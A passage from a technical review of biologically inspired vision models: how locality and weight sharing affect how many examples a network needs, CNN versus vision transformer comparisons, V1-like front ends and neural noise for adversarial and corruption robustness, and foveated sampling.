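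The result also requires an orthogonally equivariant training algorithm, which excludes Adam and AdaGrad, two popular algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight. The order of the pixels still doesn't affect these algorithms, and Li and colleagues proved a weaker result for them. In their task, the network must decide whether two white pixels on a black background are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. Any method unaffected by pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error rate to 25%, while a CNN can learn the rule perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

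The theorem does not cover data augmentation either. Shifted copies of each training image contain information about which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels does affect a fully connected network trained on them.

### Locality and weight sharing measured separately

Li and colleagues' comparison varies local filters and shared weights together, because a CNN has both. Only local filters have a clear biological counterpart. Researchers separate the two with a locally connected network, which is closer to the cortex than a CNN because the small filter at each position has its own weights.

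Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, analysed all three kinds of network on one artificial task. Each image has k patches of d pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains a pattern or its negative, everything else is noise, and the network must decide which of the two is present. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows, with example values for 100 patches of 100 pixels. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the amount of noise, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful, and they are approximate.

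| Network | Examples needed | If k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| CNN | at most k + d | 200 |

The fully connected network has to learn which pixels form a patch, and then learn the pattern separately for every patch. Local filters specify the patches in advance, and weight sharing lets the network learn the pattern once for all positions. In this illustration, each reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 50, so weight sharing, which is biologically implausible, contributes about as much as local filters, which are plausible.

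Weight sharing helps when a pattern can appear anywhere in the image. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) analysed a task in which the informative pixels stay in one place, and found that locally connected networks, which don't share weights, did as well as CNNs.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated the whole course of training in a simplified model with P positions. When the contents of the positions are unrelated, a CNN learns exactly P times faster than a locally connected network, because each image trains the CNN's one filter on all P positions but trains each filter in the locally connected network on only one. Locality also helps, though less. The number of examples a CNN needs is proportional to D, the number of features at each position, if its filter is the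 right size, and to D log D if its filter is too large.

In photographs, however, neighbouring positions tend to look alike, and in Mori and Weber's model such correlations can reduce the advantage of weight sharing. With four positions and a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected network learned faster than the CNN at the same step size. Correlations also make a CNN more sensitive to wrong labels, because an error in the shared filter affects every position and the effects add up. With six positions and the same correlation, the CNN's final error is about 3.2 times the locally connected network's, according to their formulas. When each network had its own best step size, the locally connected network was ahead early in training and the CNN later. The model assumes that all positions are equally correlated, but correlations in photographs fade with distance, so it cannot give the size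 of the effect for real images.

A P-fold reduction lowers the amount of data needed by a fixed factor, like Model C's advantage over Model B in the earlier learning-curve example. In related work reviewed by Mori and Weber, Bietti and colleagues (2021) found a similar reduction for other symmetries. If the right answer stays the same under a set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations of the picture, building this into certain models divides the number of examples needed by roughly the number of transformations. Favero and colleagues (2021) found that in one family of models, locality changes the slope of the learning curve, while symmetry under shifts does not. If this also holds for practical networks, locality, which is the more biological of the two constraints, has the more lasting benefit.

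Waber and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified CNN task, data augmentation reduces the number of examples needed by the same factor as weight sharing, which is the number of patches. Training on shifted copies of images can therefore provide at least some of this reduction without weight sharing, but it takes more computation.

### CNNs and vision transformers as data grow

The CNN's main competitor is the vision transformer (ViT). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced it and reported that large ViTs were less accurate than comparable CNNs after training only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but slightly more accurate after training on a private Google collection of 300 million images. This looked like the crossing curves of Models A and B, with the CNN's bias helping when there was less training data but limiting accuracy when there was more.

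Later work supports the first half of that reading better than the second. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained CNNs on about four billion images. The CNNs matched the ImageNet accuracy that other researchers had reported for ViTs trained with similar compute. With more data, the CNN lost its lead but did not fall behind. The ViT's early deficit was also partly due to how it was trained. Touvron and colleagues (2021) reached competitive accuracy with ViTs trained on ImageNet alone by using heavy data augmentation, which fits the theoretical result that augmentation can replace some built-in structure.

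Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models on datasets ranging from one image per category to all of ImageNet. They measured brain alignment, or how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same images. They also compared the models' mistakes with those of primates. ResNets and EfficientNets had high brain alignment even before training. ViTs needed much more data before their alignment began to rise, but with enough data all the architectures reached similar levels.

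This again looks like an early advantage that more data can erase, though here the advantage is in resemblance to the brain, not accuracy. Convolution may not be the cause, because ConvNeXt, a newer CNN with several design features from transformers, started slowly like the ViTs. Gokce and Schrimpf also trained the ConvNeXts and ViTs with their original designers' recipes and the other models with a simpler one, so the comparison did not hold training constant.

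A more recent experiment found no accuracy advantage for convolution. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, trained networks without labels on about 64 million frames of video from head-mounted cameras. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output (a linear probe). The table gives the accuracies after their baseline training on whole frames.

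| Test | ResNet-50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all labelled images | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, 1% of labelled images | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| Average of five fine-grained tests, such as car models | 33.8% | 50.6% |

Even with about 13 labelled images per class, the CNN did not outperform the ViT. Both networks had already seen tens of millions of video frames, so only labels were scarce in that test. The ViT also has more than three times as many parameters and was trained with a different optimisation algorithm, so the comparison was not matched. A ConvNeXt with the same kind of baseline training averaged 34.3% on the five object-category tests, compared with 45.7% for the ResNet-50 and 47.7% for the ViT. The two CNNs differed far more from each other than the ResNet-50 did from the ViT, so whether a network is convolutional is a poor guide to how well it will do at this scale.

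### Networks that resemble the cortex before training

The high initial scores in Gokce and Schrimpf's study suggest that some of a CNN's resemblance to the brain comes from its structure alone. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested this idea in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described in ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. They built fully connected networks, vision transformers and CNNs with random weights, and made the last layer of each much wider. They then fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from each network's activity, using recordings from neurons in macaque areas V4 and IT and brain scans of people.

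Widening the last layer helped every design a little, but helped CNNs most. The best untrained CNNs rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting the responses of monkey IT neurons. For human brain responses, they approached AlexNet's score in early visual areas and reached about 70% of it in higher ones. Local filters contributed to this match, since performance fell when the researchers shuffled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points. The step that sets negative responses to zero also contributed, since performance fell sharply when they removed it.

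Only the network was untrained, since the researchers fitted the linear formula to brain data. A very wide random layer gives such a formula many features to combine, so the absolute scores are less informative than the advantage of CNNs over equally wide networks of other designs. This advantage supports the view of Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, that structure alone can help to explain the resemblance. Farahat (2025) concluded more narrowly, in a doctoral thesis, that random CNNs predict early visual cortex well but not late visual cortex.

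Bonner suggested that starting with the right blueprint may "dramatically accelerate learning in AI systems", because a network that already resembles the visual cortex has less left to learn. But the experiments measured resemblance to the visual cortex, not the speed of learning. Although the best untrained CNN's features predicted brain activity well, a linear classifier trained on them to recognise 365 kinds of scene did far worse than one using features from a trained AlexNet.

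HMAX is a more extreme case. Its designers modelled it on the ventral stream, with fixed V1-like filters and complex-cell pooling. It scored 13.7% when Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave it a linear probe on 100 ImageNet classes. Guessing would give about 1%, so the fixed hierarchy did extract something useful, but the group's ResNet-50, which had learned its features from video, scored about 70%. This result does not refute Bonner's suggestion, which is about networks that go on to learn.

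*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) followed networks as they learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Backpropagation removed 90% of their alignment with human V1 in the first pass through the training data. If training removes the initial resemblance to V1 so quickly, that resemblance is unlikely to be what makes the task easy to learn. However, the 90% fall may be small in absolute terms, because alignment scores can be very low to begin with. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), the untrained network beat the trained one with a correlation of only 0.053.

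A direct test would train networks that differ in their resemblance to the brain before training but match in size and tuning, using datasets of several sizes, and compare their learning curves. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* comes closer to this than the Johns Hopkins study. The paper used an evolutionary search to find CNN designs whose random-weight versions matched brain data. Designs selected for their match to late visual areas became competitive classifiers after ordinary training, but this result doesn't show how many images they needed.

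Bonner's laboratory has since reported faster category learning using a different method. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026), the gain came from adding a stage of learning without labels while keeping the architecture the same.

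## Front ends that imitate the retina and V1

A CNN's architecture makes its filters small and shared, but the network learns what they detect during training. A biologically inspired front end also fixes the first stage of processing in advance, based on measurements from the retina, the LGN or V1. The layers after it are an ordinary network trained on labelled images. Designers hope these layers will generalise better if they receive only the kind of information that early vision passes on in primates.

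In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022), Evans, Malhotra and Bowers reported that CNNs with filters shaped like early visual receptive fields were more robust to noise and generalised better. The VOneBlock, the best-known front end, also imitates the noise of real neurons.

### How the VOneBlock works

Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced the VOneBlock in 2020. It replaces a CNN's first convolution and pooling steps, and the resulting network is called a VOneNet. A ResNet50 with this front end is a VOneResNet50.

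The block begins with Gabor filters, the striped filters that HMAX also uses. Leaving out a constant, each filter has the form

G(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πfx′ + φ).

Here x′ and y′ are positions measured along and across the filter's preferred direction, σ₁ and σ₂ set its size, f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and φ shifts those cycles sideways. The designers drew these values at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1. They also had to decide how large an image would appear to the monkey. The original version treats a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, or 28 pixels per degree. Its finest filters respond most strongly to 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every 5 pixels, so the block responds only weakly to much finer detail.

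The second step imitates simple and complex cells, with 256 channels of each. A simple-cell channel keeps positive filter responses and sets negative ones to zero. A complex-cell channel combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

c = √((s₁² + s₂²)/2).

If a small shift in the pattern changes the responses s₁ and s₂ from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, the complex channel's response c stays at 0.71. The channel therefore tolerates small shifts, as complex cells do.

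The last step adds noise. When a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, a V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of the count is about equal to its mean. The VOneBlock converts each response z into an expected spike count, az + b, for a window of 25 milliseconds. It then adds random noise with that variance and converts the result back:

noisy response = z + ε/a, where ε has mean 0 and variance az + b.

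*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) gives the default constants as a = 0.35 and b = 0.07, where b represents firing without a stimulus. A unit with an expected count of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2, half the size of its signal, while a unit with an expected count of 0.25 gets noise twice the size of its signal. Single units are therefore unreliable, and the later layers must learn to combine many of them. The noise differs on every pass, in both training and testing.

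### The first results and a harder test

In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered to fool it. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) recount in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* that this training also made networks' responses more like those of V1, which gave rise to the idea for the VOneBlock. The 2020 team built a model of V1 into networks to see whether this would make them robust. The resulting VOneNets resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary CNNs, without adversarial training.

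The 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* reports that removing or altering any component of the block reduced this robustness, but every version still beat the ordinary CNN. Different components helped against different kinds of image corruption. Baidya and colleagues later combined several variants of the V1 model in one network, which improved robustness to a wider range of corruptions.

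Su and Kempe tested the block with stronger attacks. They put it in front of a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a common limit. The network classified 9.5% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 31.5% for an adversarially trained CNN. Su and Kempe attribute the more favourable comparison in 2020 to weaker attacks, which could change each pixel by only half a brightness level. CNNs without any defence usually score zero at the standard limit, so the block did provide some protection, but mostly against extremely small changes.

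### How the SubcorticalBlock works

The VOneBlock applies its V1 filters directly to the image, although real V1 receives signals that the retina and LGN have already processed. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) adds a "SubcorticalBlock" that models these earlier stages. A network with this block followed by the VOneBlock is called an EVNet (Early Vision Network).

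The new block imitates two kinds of LGN cell. Parvocellular (P) cells carry colour and fine detail, and the block models them with three channels, which compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. Magnocellular (M) cells have larger receptive fields and are insensitive to colour, and the block models them with one channel. The image goes through four stages.

**Light adaptation** subtracts the image's average brightness m from each pixel x and divides by the same average:

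x₁ = (x − m)/m.

Subtracting an image's average from a pixel and dividing by that average gives 0.5 for a pixel of 0.6 in an image with an average of 0.4. If the light halves, the values fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the result is still 0.5.

**The difference-of-Gaussians filter** compares a small central spot with a wider surrounding area:

w(r) = exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²).

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre, r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and surround, and k is the surround's relative strength. The filter responds most strongly to a spot that differs from its surroundings.

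**Contrast normalisation** divides each filter response x₂ by the typical strength of the responses around it:

x₃ = x₂/(c₅₀ + s)ⁿ.

The local contrast s is the square root of a weighted average of nearby squared responses, and c₅₀ and n control how strongly the division acts. With the fitted constants, when a response and its local contrast both rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the M-cell output rises by a factor of 2.25 and the P-cell output by a factor of 3.1, so high contrast compresses M-cell responses more, as it does in the LGN.

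Finally, Piper and colleagues added Gaussian noise in both blocks and adjusted the amounts so that variability at the V1 stage still matched its mean.

An automated search adjusted the model's constants to make the simulated cells reproduce six average properties of LGN cells, including the sizes of the centre and surround. The simulated cells were tested with drifting stripes, the way physiologists test real neurons. The match was imperfect. For example, the region that excites a P cell had a radius of 0.094 degrees in the model and 0.236 degrees in the recordings. The search also kept widening the area used for light adaptation until it covered nearly the whole image, so the final version uses one average for the entire image.

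### Results on ImageNet

Piper and colleagues trained each network three times on ImageNet, and the table gives average accuracy. The domain shifts are five sets of cartoons, drawings and other renditions. The overall score is the mean of the three robustness rows.

| | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Common corruptions | 39% | 40% | 42% |
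| Domain shifts | 33% | 37% | 38% |
| Adversarial attacks | 8% | 26% | 28% |
| Overall robustness | 26.8% | 34.5% | 36.1% |

EVResNet50's overall score is 9.3 points above ResNet50's, and nearly three quarters of that gain comes from the adversarial score, which averages twelve attacks of very different strengths. When the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of a brightness level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store, EVResNet50 scored 62.7% and ResNet50 23.4%. At one level, the scores were 38.8% and 0.4%. EVResNet50 fell to 3% at four levels and to zero at sixteen. The overall score therefore depends on which attack strengths are included.

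The gain on common corruptions is mostly a gain on noise. EVResNet50 scored 39.6% on noisy images, compared with 29.2% for ResNet50, but it was worse on the weather and lighting effects, with 30.6% compared with 36.1%. Averaging the published scores for blur, weather and digital damage, without noise, gives 40.1% for ResNet50, 39.9% for VOneResNet50 and 40.5% for EVResNet50. (EVResNet50 does lose less accuracy relative to its lower score on clean images.)

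More than half of the domain-shift gain comes from one test, ImageNet-Drawing, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 33.9%. Its images are ImageNet photographs that software turned into coloured-pencil pictures. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches collected from the web, EVResNet50 scored 22.7% and ResNet50 23.3%. The front end therefore helped with synthetic drawings but not with real sketches, although accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 2.7 points.

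EVResNet50 scores five points lower than ResNet50 on clean images and about three points higher on ImageNet-C's corrupted ones. On a mixture of the two, it would make fewer errors than ResNet50 only if more than about 60% of the images were corrupted.

These front-end studies test robustness, not sample efficiency. The researchers trained their networks on a fixed amount of data, which gives one point on a learning curve. Fixed filters leave a network with less to learn, so they might help when there are few training images, but results from one amount of data cannot show this.

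### Which components matter

Piper and colleagues then removed one component at a time and trained each altered network twice. The last column of this table covers only the weaker half of the attacks, so its values are higher than those in the previous table.

| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Domain shifts | Weaker attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 16.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
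| Full EVResNet50 | 70.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| No VOneBlock | 71.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 51.8% |
| No subcortical noise | 72.6% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 48.5% |
| No light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 55.1% |
| No contrast normalisation | 70.7% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No M cells | 70.3% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| No P cells | 60.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |

Removing the VOneBlock, which imitates V1, makes little difference. With the SubcorticalBlock alone, accuracy was slightly higher on clean and corrupted images and two points lower under attack. Most of the two blocks' benefits overlap, although Piper and colleagues describe them as synergistic. On the overall score with the weaker attacks, the VOneBlock alone adds 13.2 points to ResNet50, the SubcorticalBlock alone adds 14.8, and both together add 15.1.

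Removing subcortical noise lowered accuracy under attack by 5.3 points and raised it on clean images by 2.1. The researchers increased the noise in the VOneBlock to keep the total variability at the V1 stage the same, so noise added before the V1 filters evidently protects the network better than noise added only after them.

Contrast normalisation brought at best a small gain in accuracy, although it is one of the best-established operations in early vision. Cirincione and colleagues reported in 2022 that a similar division step inside VOneNets improved robustness to corruptions. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023) tested several V1 components on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes. Only normalisation with tuned constants improved average accuracy on corrupted images, from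 27.8% to 28.3%.

The ablations also weaken the claim that greater resemblance to V1 brings greater robustness. Piper and colleagues compared 22 response properties of each model's first stage with recordings from V1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full EVNet scored 0.826. Removing contrast normalisation or M cells lowered the score to about 0.77 but hardly changed robustness. Removing P cells raised the score to 0.845, the highest of any model compared, but lowered average accuracy on clean images, corruptions, domain shifts and attacks.

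Shape bias is equally unreliable as evidence for the biological design. It rose from 18.8% in ResNet50 to 48.9% in EVResNet50, but removing light adaptation raised it to 70% and removing the P cells raised it to 77.8%, although neither change improved robustness overall.

### Biological filters or ordinary smoothing?

A simpler explanation for the gains is that the front end discards fine detail, which many corruptions and adversarial changes alter, so any filter that suppresses it might help. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the exact mixture of V1 filters matters. They built two VOneNets for Tiny ImageNet with the same number of Gabor filters. They drew the filters' properties from measurements of V1 neurons for one network, and evenly and independently from the same ranges for the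 other. Neither network had noise, so any difference had to come from the filters.

Across the 15 corruptions, the biological version averaged 23.9% accuracy, the even version 21.8% and an ordinary ResNet18 22.2%. The biological version beat the even one on all 15. Only the version with the measured mixture outperformed the ordinary network, so having V1-like filters was not enough by itself. The gain over ResNet18 was only 1.7 points, and it came with a 1.1-point drop in accuracy on clean images.

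The likely reason is that the even mixture contains many small filters tuned to very fine stripes. These filters respond strongly, so they have a large influence on later layers, and V1 has few neurons like them. Barbulescu and colleagues reject smoothing as an explanation because both versions contain similar numbers of fine-detail filters and the biological one was slightly better on clean images. But in their analysis, the most influential channels in the biological version prefer somewhat coarser stripes, so smoothing remains a plausible part of the explanation. "Necessary" in their title is also too strong, because they compared the biological mixture with only one alternative. Without using any recordings, an engineer could choose a third mixture that also avoids the small fine-detail filters.

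Su and Kempe replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, which filters the image with small wave patterns, keeps the size of each response, and averages over neighbourhoods. The transform comes from mathematics and has no constants fitted to neurons. With a modest amount of Gaussian noise, the new network classified 20.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than twice the VOneBlock's 9.5%. Its accuracy on clean images was similar, at 56.3% compared with 58.7%. This result shows that a network can get more adversarial robustness without the monkey data. It does not count against oriented filters, because the wave patterns resemble Gabor filters.

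Filters also appear to help without noise. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, used noise-free blocks with a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 10% in relative terms with the V1 block, 12% with the retina block and 18% with both. The benefits overlapped less than in the later ImageNet experiments. With VGG16, an older CNN, the V1 block added only 2.8%, so the benefit of the same filters depends heavily on the network behind them.

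### Why noise protects a network

Dapello and colleagues investigated how the noise in a VOneNet protects it against adversarial changes. Each time the network processes the same photograph, the noise makes its responses slightly different, and over many passes these responses form a cloud. The later layers learn during training to give the same answer anywhere in the cloud. If an adversarial change is small enough, the responses to the altered image fall inside the cloud, where the network already gives the right answer.

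The researchers checked this by training a simple classifier to distinguish responses to the original image from responses to attacked versions. The weaker the attack, the more often the classifier failed, as the explanation predicts. More noise widens the clouds of responses and can hide larger attacks, but it also makes the clouds of different objects overlap, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training instead teaches the network to keep its responses to altered copies close together from layer to layer.

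Noise can make a network seem robust by masking the gradients an attacker needs. Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over eight passes at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to zero as the attack grew stronger. A network trained with noise also kept some of its extra robustness after they switched the noise off. Both results suggest that the noise did more than mask gradients, and that training with it improved the later layers.

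The noise does not have to follow the statistics of real neurons. When Dapello and colleagues replaced the neuron-like noise in VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise that was equally strong for every response and matched the original on average, the network became only marginally less robust. In Su and Kempe's VOneNet, switching to Gaussian noise reduced accuracy under attack from 9.5% to almost zero. Much of this disagreement is probably because their Gaussian noise was also weaker than the noise it replaced. It had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, whereas by their formula the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 even for a silent unit.

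Noise also needs suitable filters. When Su and Kempe kept the neuron-like noise but replaced the Gabor filters with random ones, accuracy under attack fell to 0.07%. With the Gabor filters and no noise, it was 0.9%.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether the direction of the noise matters in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026). Variability in the brain is correlated, meaning that groups of neurons tend to fluctuate together. The researchers took a small CNN trained to recognise greyscale pictures of clothing and recorded how its internal responses changed when they blurred, rotated or adversarially attacked the pictures. They then added noise with the same pattern of correlations and retrained the later layers on clean pictures.

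Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with the correlated noise, 29% with uncorrelated noise of the same total strength, and 30% without noise. For rotated pictures, the figures were 63%, 30% and 28%, respectively. The benefit mostly disappeared when the noise came from one kind of damage and the test used another, although noise derived from one adversarial attack usually helped against others. Adversarial training still did better. Under one attack, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 57% for the correlated noise.

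Preble and colleagues obtained their correlations from examples of the damage they wanted the network to resist. Their method therefore gives the network some of the information that data augmentation would supply. They partly acknowledge this when they say the brain is unlikely to learn from matched clean and damaged images. The experiment supports the idea that correlated noise can be useful, but it doesn't show that the correlations in a real visual cortex have this effect. Preble and colleagues built on work by Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) on how variability in the cortex might support generalisation from a few examples. In that work, noise derived from rotations of some images made a network more robust to rotations of other images. This is closer to sample efficiency, but the reported benefit is again robustness.

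Noise can also make a network less brain-like in other respects. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how sharply the path of a network's responses bends from one video frame to the next. Human vision appears to straighten these paths, which makes the next frame easier to predict. In a VOneNet, the V1 filters straightened the path, but the noise layer then bent it sharply and the later layers did not undo this. Adversarial training, which has no biological basis, produced straighter paths.

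### The front end compared with data augmentation

Another way to try to make a network robust is to change its training images. *PRIME* (2021) introduced a form of data augmentation that mixes random filtering, warping and colour changes. Piper and colleagues compared it with their front end and with adversarial training, using the full set of attacks.

| | Clean | Corruptions | Domain shifts | Attacks | Overall robustness |
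|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVResNet50 | 70.4% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 28.3% | 36.1% |
| ResNet50 with PRIME | 76.0% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 14.3% | 36.5% |
| VOneResNet50 with PRIME | 74.0% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| EVResNet50 with PRIME | 72.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 30.7% | 42.7% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 34.4% |

PRIME and the front end have almost the same overall score, but PRIME is 10.7 points better on corruptions and 4.7 points better on domain shifts. It also slightly improves accuracy on clean images. The front end is better only under adversarial attack, by 14 points. If the concern is fog, blur or unusual pictures, augmentation is the better choice.

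Combining the front end with PRIME raises the overall score to 42.7%, 6.2 points above PRIME alone. Almost all of this gain comes from the adversarial tests. Accuracy improves by 0.6 points on corruptions and 1.4 on domain shifts, but falls by four points on clean images. The VOneBlock alone provides most of the benefit. Adding the SubcorticalBlock raises the overall score by a further 0.6 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by another two.

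The PRIME networks had an extra 50 passes through the training data after the standard 50. This may exaggerate PRIME's advantage over EVResNet50, but it does not affect the comparison between the three networks that used PRIME. A more informative baseline would be an ordinary ResNet50 trained with PRIME and either mild adversarial training or plain noise inside the network. That would show whether the front end's remaining advantage depends on biology.

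### Dependence on the rest of the network

Piper and colleagues also attached their front end to two other CNNs. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 30.3% to 34.1% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 18% to 21.3% for the much smaller CORnet-Z. Accuracy on clean images fell by 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively, more than for ResNet50. They suggest the drops were larger because EfficientNet's designers had tuned it closely to ordinary photographs and CORnet-Z has too little spare capacity to adapt to altered input.

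Results from street scenes suggest that a strong network may not benefit from a retina-like front end. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, built a simpler version without noise. It averages five increasingly blurred copies of an image and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves mainly local contrast. They trained five networks on ordinary street photographs to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, then tested them at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The table uses the best of three versions of the front end for each network.

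| Network | Ordinary images | With contrast front end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| UPerNet | 25.7% | 29.2% |
| SegFormer | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Mask2Former | 42.1% | 46.8% |
| InternImage | 72.0% | 68.4% |

The weakest network gained 11 points, while the strongest lost 3.6. SegFormer and Mask2Former began with similar scores but moved in opposite directions, so starting accuracy does not fully explain the changes. InternImage without the front end still scored more than 25 points higher than any of the other four networks did with it, so choosing a better network helped far more than adding an artificial retina.

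## Sharp central vision and eye movements

The front ends in the previous section process the whole image at one resolution, but the retina does not. Its sharp centre, the fovea, covers a circle one to two degrees wide. V1 also devotes far more of its surface to each degree at the centre of the visual field than at the edges, which neuroscientists call cortical magnification. People compensate for the coarse periphery by moving their eyes about three times a second.

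Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) calculated in *FOVI* that V1 would have to be about 1.2 metres long, 25 times its usual length, to represent the whole visual field as sharply as it represents the centre. At its usual size, it could cover a field only three degrees wide at that sharpness. This limit on brain size is a good reason for animals to have a fovea, but it doesn't apply to computers. A fovea is worth copying in machine vision only if it saves computation, improves generalisation or reduces the number of training images needed.

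### How a model imitates the fovea

Log-polar sampling replaces the square grid of pixels with rings around a gaze point. The version in *FoAViS* (2026) uses 64 rings with 64 samples on each. The rings are evenly spaced in the logarithm of their radius, from 1 pixel to the image's width S, so ring k has the radius

r(k) = S^(k/63), for k = 0, 1, …, 63.

The rings take 4,096 samples from a 512 × 512 image, 64 times fewer than its 262,144 pixels. Neighbouring rings are about 2 pixels apart at 20 pixels from the gaze point, and about 21 pixels apart at 200 pixels from it. The formula oversamples the centre, putting 24 rings, or 1,536 samples, inside a circle that contains only about 314 pixels. Blauch and colleagues reduce this oversampling by spacing the rings evenly in log(r + a), where a larger constant a makes the sampling more uniform.

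Rotating or enlarging an object around the gaze point mostly shifts its log-polar image, as *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains. A CNN tolerates small shifts, so with log-polar input it should also tolerate some rotation and scaling. But if the gaze point misses the object, the object's log-polar image is distorted.

Some researchers instead blur the image more and more towards its edges, which removes detail but leaves the number of pixels unchanged. Others keep only a square around the gaze point. Models of infant vision also use blur, but that blur covers the whole image and fades during training.

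A glimpse model takes several such samples in sequence. In *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven*, Prisadnikov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) cut 16 squares of different sizes around one gaze point and shrink each to 16 by 16 pixels. Each glimpse therefore contains 4,096 pixels, however large the image is. The smallest square shows fine detail and the largest covers most of the image. A transformer uses these patches to update its memory, and a second network uses the memory to choose the next gaze point.

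### Fewer pixels, less computation

Most papers on foveated models report that, once trained, these models use less computation to process an image. For example, the glimpse model in *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (2026) needed 4.7% of the full-image model's computation on photographs of everyday scenes. It identified objects with 50.9% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the full-image model.

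A fairer comparison is with an ordinary low-resolution image that has the same number of pixels. Blauch and colleagues made this comparison by adapting DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large dataset. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and billions of operations per image for the smaller of their two models.

| Input | Samples | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 50,176 | 6.16 | 79.4% |
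| Foveated, one glimpse | 3,976 | 2.04 | 70.0% |
| Uniform low resolution, one glimpse | 4,096 | 2.02 | 69.3% |
| Log-polar, one glimpse | 4,096 | 2.02 | 64.3% |
| Foveated, three glimpses | 11,928 | 6.12 | 73.5% |
| Uniform low resolution, three glimpses | 12,288 | 6.06 | 72.6% |

Shrinking the image saves as much computation as foveation and is less than a percentage point less accurate. Three foveated glimpses take as much computation as processing the full image once and are almost six points less accurate. The case for foveation is stronger with large images. Blauch and colleagues estimate that 20 small glimpses need about a hundredth of the computation of one pass over an image 1,024 pixels wide.

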